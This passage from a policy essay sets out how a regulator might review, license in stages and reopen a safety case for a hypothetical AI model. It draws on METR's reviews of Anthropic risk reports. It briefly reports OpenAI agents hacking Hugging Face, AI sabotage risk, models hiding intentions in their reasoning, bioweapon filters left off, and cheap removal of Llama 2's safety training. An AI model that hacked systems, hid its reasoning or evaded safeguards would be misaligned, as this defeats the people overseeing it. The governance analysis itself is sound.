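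Both companies' documents therefore lack a comparison between a risk estimate and a limit set by somebody else, which a licence of the kind Touzet and colleagues describe would require. They also have the weaknesses of any document a company writes about itself. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, found that the February report's section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion.

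The August report contains an example of a long-lasting defeater. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters were off for eleven months. An argument that relied on them would have been unsound throughout, however well they performed in tests.

Even an accurate report becomes outdated quickly. The August report describes the situation on 15 July, a month before it came out. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that such a delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long. Fenwick's safety case will also start to become outdated the day the company submits it, because criminals, hospitals and the model's users will keep changing while the regulator reads it.

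## Reviewing the case, deciding on the licence and reopening it

Fenwick's application now goes to reviewers. The evaluation group METR has published reviews of Anthropic's risk reports since 2025, and these are the closest public examples of the work Fenwick's reviewers will do. METR could not stop a release, but it did much of what a licensing reviewer would have to do.

### The reviewer's tasks

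The reviewers first check that Fenwick tested the same version it plans to sell, with the same tools and safeguards. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for example, separately checked whether an argument about Claude Opus 4 also held for Opus 4.1.

Reviewers also look for users the case leaves out. Fenwick's claims cover customers of its website, but not the contractors who rate the model's answers during training and may be using it with the filter off. About 50,000 people had similar access to Anthropic's models, through human feedback platforms where its bioweapon filters did not run. The Next Web reports that the company's February 2026 risk report had not considered those platforms as a source of risk. A reviewer who asked for a list of everyone with access might have noticed the omission.

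Next, the reviewers rerun the risk model with different inputs. They need the code and each expert's answers for this, because the totals alone don't show what drives the result. These are some of the results for ransom demands, where the limit is $150 million a year:

| Change to the risk model | No safeguards | Safeguards prevent 50% | Safeguards prevent 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $283 million | $142 million | $85 million |
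| 95th percentile is 15 times the median, not 10 | $412 million | $206 million | $124 million |
| Each successful attack costs twice as much | $566 million | $283 million | $170 million |

Fenwick claims only that its safeguards prevent half of the damage, which is no longer enough with either change. If attacks cost twice as much, even preventing 70 per cent, its best estimate, would not be enough. The reviewers should therefore find out what attacks on hospitals cost, perhaps from insurers' records, before they turn to smaller questions. Suppose the records support Fenwick's figure.

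Reviewers then challenge the weakest claims. The weakest evidence examined in METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) was a survey of 16 Anthropic employees, which the company mainly relied on to show that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent, so someone who thought the chance was 1 per cent would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was 45 per cent.

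Five employees first gave higher answers. Anthropic asked those five what they meant and then reported that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold, although one of them had never directly answered the question. METR recommended a larger survey with neutral wording and an option for chances below 1 per cent.

For Fenwick, the reviewers might use a forged letter from a clinic to try to get an approved account. They might also pay testers to look for ways past the filter, choosing people who had no part in building it.

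Reviewers can get some of the most useful evidence by asking for what the developer did not offer. In 2025, METR sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm. One was that training had not penalised the model for writing down bad intentions in its reasoning, since such penalties could teach it to hide them. Anthropic first answered that any such pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

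METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen their employer's answers, to check for misstatements. It had done only one such interview when it published, and found no substantial inconsistencies. Fenwick's reviewers could also ask for interviews, and for every test the company ran but left out of the case.

Finally, the reviewers record where they disagree with one another. If one of them expects approved users to share passwords, whoever monitors the licence can watch for that. The regulator can also use the record to find out later whose judgement was good.

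### What METR could see, and what it changed

METR's first draft of the 2025 review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones, partly because Anthropic had revised its report. METR agreed throughout with the main conclusion, that the risk of sabotage by the model was very low. The changes were worthwhile and mostly improved the argument and the disclosure of evidence, but none of them showed whether a reviewer could delay a product's release.

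METR usually reviewed models that were already in public use, and this affected its conclusions. In March 2026, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been public for weeks without a major incident. In the review of the automated research section, it said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only the company's evidence. A licensing reviewer has to decide before release, so the same weaknesses in a company's evidence would be more serious in an application.

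Reviewers' access has varied widely. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither. For a separate study that autumn, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with staff. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models and was not offered the chance to use them.

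That study examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version of the August risk report put the speed-up at less than a factor of two, while the private version expressed less certainty. METR calculated from the private version's figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

The difference matters because one of Anthropic's own safety thresholds is a doubling of the pace of progress that is plausibly due to AI, as Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but that those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold by then.

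Like Fenwick's reviewers, METR varied its assumptions. Its main analysis of benchmark scores found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The range is too wide for the benchmark scores alone to show whether the pace of progress has doubled.

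Readers cannot check much of the other evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers move faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the study at all, but suggests that Congress subpoena the full version. A regulator with a right to information could read everything and publish the reasons for its decision without revealing trade secrets.

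### Who reviews, who pays and how many people it takes

The regulator could review applications itself, rely on accredited auditors, or ask a public body such as Britain's AI Security Institute. Auditors can expand more quickly than a government department, but an auditor that depends on a developer for its next contract has a reason to be lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave top ratings to many bad mortgage securities while the banks that issued the securities paid their fees. A public institute doesn't depend on developers for contracts, though it could lose its early access to models.

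Nuclear regulators have a partial solution. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation recovers nearly all its costs from the companies it regulates, and US law requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to recover most of its budget the same way. The companies pay but do not choose their inspectors. An AI regulator could likewise charge Fenwick a fee and appoint the auditor itself.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR took no payment for its autumn study, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data.

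In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also thinks METR has too few people, and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke.

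A licensing law would deal with the last objection, because Fenwick could not end its regulator's access. The social ties are harder to remove while so few people know how to evaluate the most capable models and many of them have worked together. The regulator could at least require reviewers to declare their ties, and bar anyone who recently worked for a developer from reviewing that developer's application.

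The shortage of people may be the most serious problem. In 2025, ONR had roughly 700 staff for about 35 licensed sites, and the NRC had roughly 2,800 for 94 power reactors and many other users of nuclear material. The AI Security Institute had a little over 100 technical staff, which is a large team for research but a small one for licensing. METR's autumn study of one question at one company took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks.

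Fenwick's case involves five scenarios, two fixed requirements and a risk model. Suppose a full review takes 15 people ten weeks, and each of the four companies submits four models or major changes a year:

16 reviews × 150 person-weeks = 2,400 person-weeks

If each person works 45 weeks a year, the work would take 53 reviewers. Reviewing twenty companies would take 267. Neither figure includes the staff who write rules, monitor incidents or defend decisions in court.

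More reviewers will not help if developers give them no definite claims to check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that discussion of audits has got ahead of the science, because companies rarely make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could verify or falsify. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI's assessment of twelve companies' frameworks, supports that complaint. It scored the frameworks on 65 criteria, from risk modelling to board oversight. The median score was 18 per cent, with Anthropic highest at 34 per cent and Cohere lowest at 8 per cent. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining a risk tolerance, and most scored close to zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. The median was 16 per cent for identifying risks, which includes risk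 modelling, and 17 per cent for analysing and evaluating them.

A company that adopted every best practice among the twelve companies would score 54 per cent overall, but only 39 per cent on analysis and evaluation. Companies could therefore improve their governance a good deal by copying one another, but copying would help less with comparing risk against a limit.

The scores measure what companies have promised in writing, which may be more or less than they do. SaferAI also took its criteria from Campos and colleagues' framework, which some of the same people wrote, so a company that manages risk well by another method could score badly. But the criteria on tolerance and modelling are close to what a licensing regulator would ask for, and no company is nearly ready to meet those.

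### The decision on Fenwick-3

The regulator can grant the licence Fenwick asked for, grant it with conditions, allow a staged release, or refuse. It starts with the fixed requirements.

Suppose the reviewers hold an unannounced drill on a Sunday, and Fenwick takes 110 minutes to cut off access because the engineer on duty has to find a vice-president to approve it. The limit is an hour, so the regulator withholds the licence. Fenwick then authorises the engineer on duty to act alone and passes a second drill in 35 minutes.

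Fenwick's licence should also require the company to look for misuse and to test how quickly it detects it, because a quick shutdown is useful only if somebody notices the problem. In 2026, contractors exploited a flaw to use Anthropic's models for things outside their assigned work. The models included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside tip, but the flaw had been exploitable for several weeks.

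The regulator then considers Fenwick's best estimate of ransom demands, $85 million a year. There is a 10 per cent chance that Fenwick's argument is wrong and the damage would be $1 billion. This raises the expected total to $176.5 million, so granting the licence in full would exceed the limit. Refusing it would prevent that damage but also deprive hospitals of a tool for repairing their software.

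A licence that the regulator can withdraw changes the calculation. If the argument is wrong, but the regulator discovers this and stops the release within three months, the damage in that case is about $250 million:

0.9 × $85 million + 0.1 × $250 million = $101.5 million

That is within the limit. If the regulator took nine months, the total would be $151.5 million, just over the limit. The calculation is somewhat optimistic, because criminals would still know about any software flaws they had already found.

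The regulator might therefore license Fenwick-3 in three stages. For the first three months, only 200 vetted security teams may use it. Several thousand approved customers may use it for the next three months. After that, Fenwick may open the website to everyone, with the hacking tools still limited to approved accounts. Before each new stage, Fenwick must submit its incident records and wait for the regulator's consent. The licence expires after 12 months.

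A first stage without incidents should not reassure the regulator much. Vetted security teams are unlikely to attack hospitals, so their good behaviour is weak evidence of what the public will do. The first stage can show whether the account checks work and whether users find abilities that the testers missed. The second stage provides better evidence about misuse, which is a reason to include some ordinary customers in it.

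### Keeping the case up to date

British reactors undergo a review every ten years, which would be far too slow for AI models. METR finished its review of Anthropic's February report on 27 April 2026, and by then Anthropic had a more capable model, Mythos Preview, which neither the report nor the review covered. METR also found that models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold by mid-July, but this finding did not appear until November, 16 weeks later.

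More frequent reviews would help, but reviews on fixed dates will always miss some changes. In 2024, Carmen Cârlan and colleagues proposed "dynamic safety cases", in which software links each claim to the evidence and system settings behind it. When one of these changes, the software marks the claims that somebody needs to check again. The developer also chooses safety performance indicators, which are measurements that should stay within a certain range as long as a claim is true. This idea comes from the UL 4600 standard for autonomous vehicles. Cârlan and colleagues tried the approach on the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues. They stress that the initial argument still has to be sound, especially for severe risks.

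Fenwick's licence could turn such indicators into legal triggers:

| What changes | Claim in doubt | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Fenwick wants to add a tool that runs attacks automatically | Testing showed the model's full ability | New approval before release |
| The filter misses twice as many harmful requests as it did in tests | The safeguards prevent half of the damage | Report within a day, then a review |
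| Somebody publishes a way past the account check and the filter | Unapproved users cannot reach the tools | Immediate suspension of the tools |
| Successful ransom attacks exceed 20 in a quarter | The risk estimate | New run of the risk model |
| A rival publishes the weights of an equally capable model | Refusing access prevents harm | Review of the conditions |

The fourth trigger shows how much incident data can reveal. Before Fenwick-3, criminals carried out about 20 successful attacks a year, or five a quarter. Each attack does about $2.5 million of damage, so $85 million of added damage a year means eight or nine more attacks a quarter, for a total of about 14. If the added damage were really $1 billion a year, the total would be about 105 a quarter, and the increase would be obvious.

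A smaller error is much harder to detect. If the added damage were $170 million a year, slightly over the limit, the regulator should expect about 22 attacks a quarter. A count of 17 would be unsurprising whether or not Fenwick was over the limit. That count might also be due to another company's model, or to hospitals reporting more of the attacks they suffer. The regulator can therefore use incident data to protect the public from a badly wrong estimate, but not to confirm that Fenwick is just within its limit.

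Indicators can also fail together with the safeguards they measure. At Anthropic, the setting that switched off the bioweapon filters on the feedback platforms also stopped flagged traffic from being recorded for review, so no alert could be raised. The company later had another AI model search the old conversations, and the model marked 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate tests. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Linking software of the kind Cârlan and colleagues describe would not have helped, because it checks existing claims and Anthropic's February report had made none about those platforms.

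Anthropic then raised its rating of the risk its models posed in February from "very low" to "low". It also now thinks it more likely that other problems of the same sort remain undiscovered. Under a licence, a discovery like this should reopen the whole case, because it casts doubt on how well the developer knows its own systems as well as on one filter.

Companies already act on their own triggers. OpenAI paused parts of the development of its Astra model in August 2026 after internal tests found that the model had crossed a "critical" cybersecurity threshold, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). Eleven days later, it said it would slow development while it overhauled its research systems. This followed the July incident in which its agents hacked Hugging Face, which surprised company officials, according to the same source. In both cases, OpenAI decided for itself what counted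 as a trigger and how long to wait. With a licence, Fenwick and its customers would know in advance which events would stop its sales.

Withdrawing the licence could harm those customers. After a year, hundreds of hospitals may rely on Fenwick-3 to check their software, and a sudden shutdown would leave them exposed just as attackers were learning a new method. The licence should therefore require a plan for suspension, for example one that keeps the model available to vetted security teams while everyone else loses access. Without such a plan, officials may hesitate to suspend the licence.

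### Why published weights need a stricter first decision

The staged licence works only if Fenwick keeps the weights on its own computers, because nobody can recall published copies. Even a restricted release gives little control. In 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online for anyone to download.

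The safeguards would also be lost, because an account check does not work on a criminal's own computer and a user can leave out the filter. Refusals that developers train into the model are also easy to remove. In 2023, Simon Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2's largest chat model with one graphics processor and less than $200.

If Fenwick applied to publish its weights, the reviewers would therefore have to use the estimate for the model without safeguards, which is $283 million a year for ransom demands, and the application would fail. They would also have to allow for later changes, since users might train the model further on examples of successful attacks or connect it to tools that don't exist yet.

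The largest difference is in the damage done if Fenwick's argument is wrong. Suppose there is the same 10 per cent chance that it fails, and that failure causes $1 billion of damage a year. If the regulator can stop the release within three months, this adds $25 million of expected damage. If the weights are public and the damage continues for five years, it adds $500 million. The second figure would probably be lower in practice, because hospitals would improve their defences, but the regulator could no longer do anything to limit the damage.

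A regulator should therefore require a wider safety margin and stronger evidence for published weights than for the same model on a website. It could also tell Fenwick to sell access for a year first and apply again with the incident records. By then, hospitals may have repaired many of the flaws that the model can find. The delay would hurt researchers and small companies, who benefit from models they can run and modify themselves.

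Theft has the same effect as publication, so every safety case should cover the security of the weights. If there were a 10 per cent chance that somebody would steal and publish Fenwick's weights at the start of the year, expected damage from ransom demands would rise from $85 million to about $105 million in that year alone.

### Signs that the system is failing

A licensing system can keep issuing licences long after it has stopped controlling risk. One sign would be a series of estimates that all fall just below the limit. Some clustering is natural, because a developer will add safeguards until its model passes and then stop. But estimates as uncertain as Fenwick's should sometimes turn out too high and sometimes too low. If applicants regularly predict damage of $140 million and the actual figure is regularly nearer $300 million, they are probably working backwards from the limit. The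 regulator can detect this only if it keeps the old estimates and compares them with the actual damage.

Another sign is a case that nobody has read in full, as happened with the Nimrod safety case. Long documents and short deadlines make this likely, and AI might too. For its August report, Anthropic had one of its models compare a draft with internal records, which took 24 minutes. The model made three criticisms that the company called fair, so the check was useful, but a regulator could easily start to treat such checks as a substitute for reading. The regulator could test its staff by planting errors in a practice application, as Murray and colleagues did with their cybersecurity specialist, and counting how many the reviewers found. It should also worry if months pass without any application being returned with serious questions.

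The clearest warning sign is a threshold that moves after an application arrives. Companies can already move their own thresholds. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" attackers, but now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to its August report, Anthropic's models may give significant uplift to relevant attackers but do not meet the new threshold. The company may have had good reasons for the change, since "significantly help" is vague. SaferAI found that several companies' commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification, and that without a record of changes, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible correction from a weakening of the commitment.

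A regulator will face the same temptation when a popular model narrowly fails, but any new limit should apply only to later applications.
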